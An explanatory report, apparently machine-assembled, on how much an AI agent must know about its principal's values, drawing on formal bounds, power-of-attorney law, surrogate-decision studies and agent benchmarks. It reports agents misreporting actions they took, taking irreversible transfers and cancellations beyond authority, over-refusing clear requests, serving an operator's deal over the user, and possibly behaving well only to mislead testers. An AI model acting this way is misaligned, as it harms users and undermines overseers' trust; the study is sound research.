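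The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are unrelated, so an agent that learns one outcome is bad can't infer anything about the others. But real preferences are related. Someone who dislikes one noisy hotel, for example, will probably dislike another. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, and the values of different groups are unrelated. The formula is the same, except that $p$ is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in the most attainable group.

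They argue that this hardly helps the coding agent, because a group is no more attainable than a single outcome if the environment isn't random and all the outcomes in the group are possible or impossible together. But the bound depends heavily on the outcomes being linked in this way. Suppose a group contains a thousand outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being possible. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63 per cent of the time, and the bound falls from 2,300 bits to less than 4.

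Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on the task. Some quiet hotel room near the meeting in Lyon is nearly always free, even if any particular room rarely is. For the grid, the principal would have to define a group such as "the lights stay on and nobody has tampered with anything" well enough that a very clever agent couldn't find an exception, which brings back the original problem.

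### Where the four properties come in

The length of a task affects attainability. Suppose each step includes one event outside the agent's control that is equally likely to go either way. After ten steps, the chance of any exact sequence of events is one in 1,024, and the bound is about 2,400 bits. After twenty steps, the bound is about 2.4 million bits. This is consistent with the earlier result on imitation, where a longer task needed no more demonstrations, because a single rule covered every step in that case, while here each sequence of events has its own value. If the principal doesn't care how most of the events turn out, many sequences belong to the same group, and the extra length may add very little to the bound.

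Breadth can lower the baseline. Suppose an outcome is acceptable only if every area of the principal's life turns out all right, and an agent with an arbitrary goal leaves any one area all right one time in ten. The baseline is then 0.01 with two areas and 0.0001 with four. According to the table, doubling the number of areas raises the requirement from 2,300 to 5,600 bits, a substantial increase but much smaller than the effect of the extra ten steps.

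The bound doesn't depend on the absolute size of the stakes. Values in the model lie between −1 and 1, so making everything ten times as important doesn't change the bound. A principal who will tolerate less of the possible loss can set a higher threshold. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly more than doubles how much the agent must know.

Reversibility doesn't appear in the formula, because the principal sets the proxy at the start and never corrects it. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent that kept learning from its principal during the task would need less information at the start.

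The rival view therefore partly overlaps with the four properties. The stakes of a task, for example, depend partly on who does it. When the third agent works on the hotel booking, the nightclub's staff could lose their jobs and the consultant could end up in court, which are worse results than a bad night's sleep. A very capable agent can turn a narrow, low-stakes task into one with broad effects and high stakes, even though the request hasn't changed.

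### What the agent may already know

The bound also assumes that the agent starts with no idea which outcomes people prefer, so anything it has learned about human preferences from other sources counts towards the total. This makes some of the large numbers less alarming. For example, 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, about the plain text of a short novel, and language models train on many millions of times as much text. Much of that text has nothing to do with values, but the principal may not have to supply most of the bits.

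An agent can also learn about its principal's values from the state of the world. A later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), points out that people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves, so its present state is evidence of what they like. People have also evolved to like some things that were already there, such as oxygen. An agent that noticed the consultant was at home every Sunday could guess that Sundays matter without being told.

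The later paper redefines catastrophe with this in mind. Its upper reference point, $V^{\emptyset}$, is what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. The lower one, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, a result $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

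In a small simulated world where a person is gradually improving things, the upper value is about 7.8 and the lower one is 0. With $\eta$ at 0.5, any value below 3.9 counts as a catastrophe, because the agent has undone at least half of the difference. A robot that knocks over a vase makes things worse than if nobody had switched it on, but does far too little damage to count as a catastrophe.

Marklund and colleagues also use the block-building game Minecraft as an example. If someone has spent months building a city and an agent rearranges all the blocks at random, the city disappears. That is catastrophic, but still much better than the worst possible outcome, which for a player terrified of spiders might be a city of giant spider-shaped buildings. The example reasonably illustrates the danger from an agent that is indifferent rather than malicious. It also suggests why an instruction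 to leave most things alone, like the penalties for side effects, could convey a lot about a person's values with very little detail.

### Why a weaker agent can make do with less

If a very capable agent needs too much information, the principal could limit how hard it pursues its goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can work with very little information, a result they call Goldilocks' Law.

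For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 plans. Five hundred are good and worth 1 each to the principal, 499 do nothing and are worth 0, and one exploits a loophole and is worth −10. The proxy scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the loophole plan 2. The agent picks a plan at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the plan's proxy score and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the agent favours high scores.

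| $\lambda$ | Chance of the loophole | Average value to the principal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 23% | −1.51 |
| No limit | 100% | −10 |

The same flawed proxy is helpful when $\lambda$ is 2 and disastrous when $\lambda$ has no limit. A weak preference for high scores mostly moves the agent from useless plans to good ones, because there are so many good plans. A strong preference leads it to the plan with the highest score.

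The general theorem is that, for any number of bits above zero, an agent using some proxy of that size and some level of $\lambda$ will do better than an agent that knows nothing. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. However, the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right $\lambda$, and the improvement could be tiny. In the example, someone who saw only the proxy scores couldn't have known that 2 was safe and 5 wasn't.

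AI developers already limit optimisation in roughly this way, often by penalising a language model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself or by stopping its training early. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), developers train general-purpose models in several stages with different objectives, partly because no single objective captures everything they want, and keep each stage close to the one before. This may be one reason why today's models can do useful work with only a rough idea of what their users value. But an agent that stays close to familiar behaviour is also less likely to find, for example, a cure for a disease that nobody knows how to treat.

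### Ruling out actions instead of ranking outcomes

Marklund and colleagues' bound covers only goals that judge the agent by outcomes, not rules about the action itself, such as "don't send false complaints". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that safety could rest mainly on such rules. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI systems built with current methods will have strange goals and cause a catastrophe.

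Carlsmith accepts for the sake of argument that an AI pursuing even slightly wrong long-term goals as hard as it can will produce a world that people find almost worthless. But he thinks an AI that follows instructions and rejects certain kinds of action, such as resisting being switched off or trying to take power, would be enough. He doesn't think anyone should be building an AI that they would trust to run the world without correction.

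He expects this to tolerate much more error, and compares the difference to that between recognising pictures of cats and creating the most cat-like picture possible. A program with a slightly odd idea of what a cat is can still sort ordinary photographs correctly. If it searched every possible image for the best match to its idea, it might produce something no person would call a cat. A rule against dishonesty works more like sorting. An honest person discards the dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Two people can therefore define honesty a little differently and both be trustworthy in nearly every real situation.

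If this is right, an agent needs to recognise a limited number of things it must not do, rather than know how its principal would rank every possible future. *Giving AIs safe motivations*, an earlier essay in Carlsmith's series, adds that the worst of the prohibited actions, such as sabotage or directly harming people, plainly go against almost any reasonable instruction. An agent can probably recognise them from general knowledge, as it can with deleting a live database.

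Carlsmith admits several weaknesses. The most important may be that an agent with a rule against one harmful action can look for the nearest one the rule allows. If the Lyon agent may not send false complaints about the nightclub, it might send hundreds of true but trivial ones. This problem grows with capability. Rules that exclude 99 per cent of harmful plans would probably be enough for an agent that could think of only five, but would leave about ten open to one that could think of a thousand.

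A rule also needs the right weight. If it counts for too little, the agent will break it when enough is at stake, and if it is absolute, the agent may become too cautious to be useful. Some agents will have to pursue long-term results anyway because people will ask them to, for instance, make money over ten years without breaking the law. The goal of making money then gives the agent a constant reason to look for gaps in the rule.

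The remaining worries are about whether good behaviour will last. An agent may follow the rules whenever it has no chance to do serious harm, then behave differently when it gets one. It could even be behaving well to mislead its testers. Carlsmith thinks current models' fairly good behaviour in unfamiliar situations is some evidence against the first worry, but he takes both seriously. He is most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, partly because people can still restrict what they are able to do. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on rules to restrain AIs that are much cleverer than people and have strange motives.

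So his argument implies that an agent needs to know less about its principal's values, but how much it needs to know still depends on how capable it is. The rules can be short when the agent has few ways around them, but they must get better as it finds more.

### Skill and reach

A more capable agent may choose better among the same actions, or it may have more actions available. Only the second clearly requires it to know more about its principal's values. A chess program that beats every human has no more information about its owner's values than one that loses to a child. It chooses much better among the same legal moves. The third Lyon agent is different because it has more actions available.

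*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent by its accuracy (how good its beliefs about the world are), its alignment (how closely its values match the principal's) and its reach (the choices available to it). The principal should delegate if these three together give better results than the principal would get by acting alone.

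In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it closed and get nothing. The average is 2, so she opens it. Bob can make a better-informed choice because he can learn one value that isn't in the box. If he shared Alice's values, she would average 2.33 by letting him choose. But Bob values every payoff either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does, so he sometimes opens a bad box or refuses a good one. She therefore averages 1.92 when he chooses, slightly less than the 2 she gets by deciding for herself. His better information raises her average by 0.33, and his different values lower it by 0.42.

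Another example varies only reach. Alice can open three boxes, with average contents of 2, 0 and −1.67. Bob can open the same three and two more, with averages of 2.5 and 5. They hold the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box unless its average is negative. If every available box is equally likely to come up, Alice makes 0.67 per box and Bob makes 1.90 for her. She would gain from using him even if they had a mild conflict of interest because he charged a fee of 1 each time.

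The example also shows how reach can make a conflict of interest more dangerous. If Bob earns a commission on every box, he opens them all. With Alice's three boxes, this lowers her average from 0.67 to 0.11. With all five, her average falls from 1.90 to 1.57, which is still better than she would do alone. If there is also a sixth box that always contains −100, Bob opens that too, and her average falls to about −15. His values are the same in each case, but they did little harm until he could reach the sixth box.

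To avoid this, Bob would only need to know, and care, that the sixth box is terrible for Alice. He wouldn't need a complete account of her values. The two boxes that gave him a wider reach without danger required no new knowledge. This suggests that Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for most agents. How much more an agent must know depends on what its new options are and whether it could misjudge them badly. It might need a whole morality only if those options could include practically anything.

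Herrmann and colleagues prove that if Alice is willing to let Bob make *any* decision for her, she would have to agree with his preferences between actions once she learned what he believes and values. Bob is then close to Yudkowsky's safe genie, which shares all its owner's standards of judgment. If Alice delegates only a limited set of decisions, she can accept much larger differences between herself and Bob.

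In practice, Alice may not know how accurate or well aligned Bob is, or which boxes he can reach. She could learn by letting him choose a few times and watching the results, but Herrmann and colleagues warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. If Bob chose the sixth box first, Alice would lose as much as she could expect to gain from more than sixty of the others.

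## What do the law and record of human proxies show?

A principal who falls into a coma can't answer an agent's questions or object to its mistakes. People have long prepared for this by naming a relative or friend to decide for them. Lawyers have had to decide what the principal must spell out for such a proxy, and medical researchers have measured how much proxies know about the principal's values.

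In the United States, a power of attorney is a document that authorises an agent to act in the principal's place. The *Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, completed in 2006, is a model law that states can adopt, often with changes. More than 30 had done so by November 2023, according to Greenleaf Trust's *New Michigan Durable Power of Attorney Act* (2023). The Act covers money and property but not medical decisions.

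### What the principal has to put in writing

Under the Act, a long delegation needs no more instructions than a short one. A power of attorney is durable by default, which means it stays in force if the principal can no longer manage their own affairs. It also doesn't expire with age, so an agent could first use it twenty years after the principal signed it. An earlier uniform law had the opposite default. The Act's drafters reversed it because they assumed most people would rather have a durable power than risk needing a guardian.

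The Act's standard form lets a principal grant broad authority just by initialing it. The form lists thirteen subjects, including real property, taxes, retirement plans and the running of a business, and the principal can initial each one they want to include or a single line that covers them all. There is space for special instructions, but the form doesn't require the principal to explain how they weigh one subject against another.

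An agent doesn't need express permission for a transaction just because it is large. An agent with general authority over real property can sell or mortgage the principal's home, and one with general authority over a business can liquidate it. But neither agent can give $50 to the principal's neighbour unless the document expressly allows gifts. The Act also requires express permission to create or change a trust, to change who receives an insurance payout or a jointly owned house when the principal dies, to give up a survivor's pension, and to pass the agent's authority to someone else.

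| What changes | Example | What the principal must write |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Managing a bank account for twenty years instead of a week | Nothing extra |
| Breadth | Managing taxes and a business as well | Initials for each subject, or for all thirteen at once |
| Size of the sum | Selling the family home | Nothing beyond general authority over real property |
| Who gets the property | Giving $50 to a neighbour | Express permission for gifts |

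The drafters' comments justify the express permissions by the risk these acts pose to the principal's property and to their plans for who will inherit it. That sounds like a rule about stakes, but the size of the sum plainly isn't what triggers it. Nor is it simply a rule about irreversible acts. The buyer of a house has no more duty to sell it back than the neighbour has to return the $50. The sale does at least leave the principal with the price of the house, so in money it largely makes up for itself. (It doesn't for someone who hoped to die at home.)

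Most of the listed acts decide who gets the principal's property. An outsider can check whether a house sold for a fair price, but can't work out from general knowledge whether its owner would rather leave the money to a daughter or to a church. On this reading, the law requires the particular principal to state their wishes where people's wishes differ and no outside standard can replace them.

Even then, the Act requires the principal to say very little. A principal who initials "Make a gift" authorizes the agent to make gifts without specifying who should receive them. By default, the Act caps each gift at an amount tied to the federal tax exemption and lists factors for the agent to consider, such as the principal's past gifts.

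The need to prevent theft could also explain the list. A dishonest agent can empty an account most easily by making gifts or naming a new beneficiary. The introductory note in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Maine Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2009) describes the express permissions as safeguards against abuse. Another default rule bars an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant from using the power to benefit themselves. An agent could know the principal's values perfectly and still steal, so rules like these don't show how much an agent needs to know. Both explanations fit the rule on gifts, so the whole list shouldn't be treated as a measure of how well an agent must know the principal's values.

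### Known wishes first, best interest otherwise

The Act requires an agent to follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent actually knows them, and otherwise to act in the principal's best interest. No power of attorney can remove this duty. The drafters put expectations first to protect people's right to run their own lives, even after they lose the ability to do so. Lawyers call the expectations standard substituted judgment, because the agent tries to decide as the principal would have.

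The same rule covers an afternoon's errand and twenty years of managing an estate, and it sets no minimum for how much the agent must know about the principal's values. An agent who knows nothing of the principal's wishes can still act on general knowledge of what is good for people and on facts about the principal's situation.

Principals with unusual wishes therefore have the most to explain. The comments give the example of someone who wants to help their agent's family by investing in the agent's business. Without a clear statement of that wish, the investment could look like a breach of the agent's duties. The comments recommend a written record whenever the principal's wishes might conflict with what an outsider would think best for the principal.

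Best interest is a workable fallback partly because most of the thirteen subjects are about money, so an agent can compare a tax bill with a repair bill without learning any new trade-off. Health is harder to value in money, and the Act leaves it out because other laws cover it. According to the comments, financial and medical decisions often depend on each other. By default, the financial agent must cooperate with whoever makes the medical decisions. But if they are deciding whether to sell the house to pay for nursing at home, neither will learn from cooperating how much the principal would give up to stay there. The two agents are in the same position as the family's separate advisers on jobs and schools.

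A durable power also continues after the principal can no longer check on the agent, so the Act lets relatives, caregivers and some public agencies ask a court to review what the agent has done. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) makes record-keeping compulsory, whereas the model law lets the principal waive it. Another version of the duties, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Agent's duties*, requires the agent to keep in regular contact with the principal where practicable. These rules make a long task safer by adding check-ins or substitutes for them, but they don't add to what the agent knows about the principal's values.

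### How well do relatives predict a patient's choices?

Suppose a doctor asks a woman whether her unconscious husband would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if his heart stopped. She can answer in a minute, and the question is about one treatment, but if doctors act on a mistaken "no", nobody can undo it. If an agent needed to know its principal's values mainly because of a task's length and breadth, this should be one of the easier decisions to delegate, especially to someone who has known the principal for decades.

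Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, combined 16 studies of the accuracy of such proxies, known as surrogates. The studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 hypothetical scenarios. Patients said which treatments they would want in each scenario, and the surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. The same researchers explain in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that studies must use scenarios because incapacitated patients cannot be asked what they want. More than 90 per cent of the scenarios involved life-saving or life-sustaining treatment.

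The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time across 19,526 pairs of answers. They did no better when the patient had chosen them than when they were simply next of kin. If patients were evenly split between two answers, and surrogates made both kinds of mistake equally often, a surrogate's answer would provide about a tenth of a bit of information about the patient's.

Even that may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes, because a surrogate can often be right by giving the answer that most people would give. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013) reports results for 200 pairs of patients and surrogates. In one scenario, the patient could have a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates predicted the choice correctly for 192 patients (96 per cent), but 195 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger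 who guessed "yes" every time would have done slightly better. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

The next scenario offered a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug. Only 19 patients wanted the procedure, and their surrogates correctly predicted this for two of them. Surrogates were right about 174 patients in all, while a stranger who always guessed "no" would have been right about 181.

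*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) goes further and calls surrogates in general no more reliable than chance. The stroke results come close to that, but the 68 per cent figure doesn't establish it, because its meaning depends on how divided the patients' preferences were. Accuracy also varies widely between studies. In research on dementia and similar conditions, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) found a median of 71 per cent and a range from 33 to 100.

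Nearly everyone wants the same thing with the clot-dissolving drug, as with the airliner. The agent needs personal knowledge of the patients who differ from the majority, and surrogates did worst with those patients.

### Does talking beforehand help?

Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate. The dementia review does include a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which prior discussion was associated with substantially higher accuracy, but pairs who talk about death may already understand each other better.

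Discussion does seem to make surrogates more confident. According to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), surrogates who have discussed the patient's wishes are less likely to say they don't know what the patient wants, although their predictions may be no better. In interviews for *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* (2020), surrogates drew on past talks with their partner to reassure themselves that they were deciding correctly. More confidence without more accuracy is a problem when stakes are high, because a confident agent sees less reason to ask anyone else. The 2020 study also found that surrogates couldn't entirely set their own wishes aside, and that some errors might come from differences in attitude to risk rather than a misunderstanding of the partner's wishes.

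One reason talking helps so little may be that patients don't have the answers either. *Nurse-led advance care planning with older people who have end-stage kidney disease* (2020) reports a small British trial in which patients could say in broad terms that they wanted to continue dialysis or would not want to live in a vegetative state, but many couldn't say what they would want in specific circumstances. Only ten surrogates took full part in the planning, and three of them moved closer to the patient's view.

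A patient can also leave written instructions, called an advance directive. Most people never do, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025), and existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Instructions can also become outdated. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A medical proxy's task begins when the patient appoints them, so it can last decades even if the decision takes a minute.

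Knowledge of a principal's values may also fail to reach the person who acts. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) reports a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2 per cent of the time. Better knowledge of values wouldn't fix that, just as it wouldn't have stopped Claudius from bringing back its discounts.

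### Predicting from statistics or from a person's own writing

If surrogates often do no better than a guess at the popular answer, a statistical model could make that guess instead. In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) describes how it would work. Researchers would survey many people about their age, religion, education, health, values and treatment preferences, and the model would estimate what a similar incapacitated patient would probably want. Rid and Wendler thought it could do at least as well as surrogates for an average person.

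Predicting a patient's preferences from those of people with the same characteristics works for typical patients, but it can't identify the exceptions. A newer proposal, the Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, would train a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and other records.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that this gains nothing. If the records contain relevant evidence of what the patient wanted, people can read it directly and see more of its context. If they don't, the model will still produce a plausible answer, but one based on what people in general prefer. The argument is strong for a patient who once wrote an email about ventilators, but seems weaker for someone who left thousands of small hints, which no doctor or relative would have time to read. But a model would have to infer the values behind those hints, and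 Ashkinaze and colleagues found that older models were bad at this.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends personalised predictors on the grounds that the most important cases are those where no treatment is medically superior, each has different risks and benefits, and the choice depends on the patient's values. When one treatment is clearly best, doctors can simply give it. This is a good reason to want a personalised predictor, but it isn't evidence that one would work. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, research as of 2026 had not yet shown whether AI predicts patients' preferences better or worse than surrogates do.

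Some surrogates wouldn't use a prediction of the patient's preferences even if it were accurate. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of using a predictor, while the other five said they decided by the patient's best interests. A study cited in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) found that 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on their preferences. Many surrogates therefore seem to put well-being first, whereas the law puts preferences first.

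### An AI agent as medical proxy

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, trained an AI agent to make decisions about CPR on their behalf. Six of them couldn't name a person they would trust to make those decisions.

Participants first chose the daily activities and goals of care that mattered most to them, and rated from 1 to 10 how they would trade a longer life against pain and against cost. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives in disagreement. For each scenario, they decided whether they would want CPR, and then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons. The agent was GPT-4o, an older model. "Training" it meant adding the participant's settings and latest feedback to the next prompt, without retraining the model.

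Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7 per cent. But in nine of those 65, they had first chosen the opposite and changed their minds after reading the agent's reasons. Its recommendation matched their own earlier choice in 56 cases, or about 75 per cent. The agent may have helped those nine participants see what they really wanted, or it may just have persuaded them. Either way, 75 per cent is the fairer figure to compare with human surrogates, who must predict a patient's choice without a chance to argue for their answer.

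Giving the most popular answer to every scenario would have matched 53 of the 75 choices, so overall the agent's knowledge of each participant added only three. The scenarios differed, however:

| Scenario | Participants who wanted CPR | Matched by the agent | Matched by the popular answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatable infection | 12 of 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Incurable cancer, one to two years left | 8 of 15 | 12 | 8 |
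| Bedbound after chemotherapy | 3 of 15 | 8 | 12 |
| Long dependency in a nursing home | 6 of 15 | 12 | 9 |
| Weeks to live, family in conflict | 3 of 15 | 12 | 12 |

The agent did better than the popular answer in the two scenarios that divided people most, and much worse in one where they largely agreed. With 15 participants this could easily be luck, but it is what we would expect if knowing a few facts about someone's values helps mainly when other people's choices are a poor guide.

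The trade-offs were not very stable. Nine participants changed at least one setting over the five rounds. Their goals of care and their ratings for pain and cost changed more than the activities they valued, which stayed mostly the same. One participant lowered both ratings from 5 to 1 after the nursing-home scenario. Ratings that can change this much in one workshop are an unreliable basis for a decision years later.

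Participants also gave the effect on their family, the expense and the chance of recovering their independence as reasons for their choices. So even a decision about a single treatment can be broad, and that breadth probably causes some of the difficulty surrogates have with it. Other participants wanted more facts before they could decide, such as what kind of stroke it was. Some imagined the agent only as a way to clarify their own thinking. Others imagined a proxy that could defend their wishes in a dispute, or one that needed a human to approve its decisions.

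### What a human proxy already knows

Most agents are family members, according to the comments to the Act, and this is partly why the power of attorney can be so short. A relative may already know which cousin the principal dislikes and why a family piano must not be sold, so nobody has to write this down. Even if a form requires nothing extra for a twenty-year delegation, the agent may still need that knowledge.

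Even an agent who is a stranger to the principal can rely on much shared background. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, explain that an agent has implied authority to do what they reasonably understand the task to require. Someone told to send a document by overnight mail for at most $100 may choose the $95 courier over the $75 postal service if the post has been unreliable. They also describe an AI shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A person sent out for eggs would probably have guessed this was too much, though during a shortage even a person might be unsure.

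Language models have picked up much of this background from human writing, so they start closer to the human stranger than to an agent with no background knowledge, but they lack a family's private history. The surrogate studies suggest that such history may help less than people expect with treatment choices, but they didn't test whether it helps with decisions about belongings or relatives.

Human agents also face legal consequences. One who spends $150 when the limit was $100 may have to pay back the $50, and one who steals can go to prison. Software can't pay damages or serve a sentence, so the law can't discipline it in the same way. Riedl and Desai warn that an AI agent might serve someone else's interests. It could buy an item for $450 when another seller offered it for $425, because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. The user may never learn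 of the cheaper offer, and telling the agent more about their values would not have saved them the $25.

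## How do today's agents and their users treat the four?

Very few of the actions that AI agents take today are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude assessed each call and classed only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as emailing a customer.

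The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than the share of actions that are irreversible. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 200 actions would have an 80 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. But irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file.

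Claude also scored the actions from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, meaning how much harm a mistake could do, which is close to stakes. Most actions scored low for risk. Autonomy didn't consistently fall as risk rose, so the scores don't clearly show that people supervise riskier actions more closely. Agents that sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. But the riskiest group listed, agents hiding code that steals access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many cases like this were security tests.

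### When agents ask and when people interrupt

Researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. By early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier. Even these are far shorter than three years of hotel bookings.

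Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but its questions increased faster than their interruptions. Complexity isn't one of the four properties, and a complex task may be long, involve many considerations or be technically hard, so the result doesn't show which of these led to the questions.

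Claude Code's reasons for stopping give a rough idea of how many of its questions might have concerned the user's values. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35 per cent of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13 per cent, and to get approval in 11 per cent. Some choices between approaches will have depended on what the user cared about, such as finishing today or having code that is easy to maintain, and others will have been purely technical. Another 21 per cent of stops were to gather test results or other diagnostic information, and 12 per cent were to request passwords or access, neither of which has much to do with values. When users interrupted, their most common reason was to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and only 5 per cent of interruptions were to change the requirements.

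People also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users who had run 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent of new users' turns. They seem to move from approving actions beforehand to correcting them afterwards. This makes sense for software, where mistakes are fairly easy to find and reverse.

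The working times and the rates of approval and interruption come from usage records. The figures for risk, autonomy, irreversibility, complexity and reasons for stopping come from Claude's own classifications, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data. They couldn't tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, or whether Claude Code had asked the right questions. A later analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but it is mainly about how well people without programming experience can direct the agent.

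### Tests of when to stop

Invented tasks make it easier to test whether an agent stops at the right moments. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with the second. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. It should go ahead if the records agree, but not if the official register gives the approved version as 2025. An agent passes a pair only if it completes the first task and refuses or asks about the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

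In the high-stakes pairs, the reason to stop is that the consequences would be out of proportion to the request.

| Model | All pairs passed | High-stakes pairs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 26.1% |
| Average of all 17 models | 45.7% | 36.4% |

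The 17 models, all since overtaken by newer ones, completed on average 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 59.1 per cent of those they shouldn't. High stakes did not make them especially careful. They did best when they lacked a necessary tool (67 per cent of pairs) and worst when two pieces of evidence conflicted (28 per cent).

Whether a task called for acting or only reporting also made little difference to how often the models stopped. When stopping was the right response, they stopped in 58.5 per cent of tasks that involved changing data or sending something, and in 61.8 per cent of tasks that only called for a report. Some changes can be undone, but a wrong report at least gives the user a chance to notice the mistake before acting on it.

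Some individual failures were serious. Seven models cancelled a user's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 transferred $500 after acknowledging that they could not carry out a required check. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only a lack of funds in the simulated account stopped them. In 2.6 per cent of the runs where an agent should have stopped, it acted and then told the user that it hadn't.

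More information would not have prevented many of these failures. In 74 per cent of the failed runs on tasks where the problem came up partway through, the agent had seen the problem and carried on anyway.

### One reservation or two

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, varied what an agent can see before it acts. In one of their tasks, a user asks the agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and there are two reservations under that name. Depending on the version of the task, the search tool lists both, shows one with a count of two, or shows one with no sign of the other. The agent can't reverse a cancellation, so it should find out which reservation the user means.

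| What the search shows | 36 earlier agents | Three newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% cancelled | None cancelled |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | None |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

These figures combine 16 tasks of the same kind. The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, opened the second record whenever they saw a count of two, and then held back. The earlier agents could usually report the count correctly if asked, but many acted on the first record anyway. A higher reasoning setting made one of them, gpt-oss-120b, open the second record in over 90 per cent of runs instead of under 10.

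Nothing in the last row suggests a second reservation, so even a careful agent has little reason to ask. Zhao and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking just as often when there are two matching records as when there is one, if everything it can look up is the same in both cases.

The agents were also tested with an instruction to act only within what the user's words authorise, and to ask if a description fits more than one record. With a count of two, the instruction cut the earlier agents' rate of acting from 54 to 9 per cent. But 16 of the 36 agents also became reluctant to carry out clear requests, and only seven became selective as intended.

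Thirteen of the earlier agents then repeated some tasks with a tool that could undo the action. Four of them went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the request named a clear record before the ambiguous one. Three went ahead 29 to 38 points more often when the search tool's description included a warning that the tool returned only the first match.

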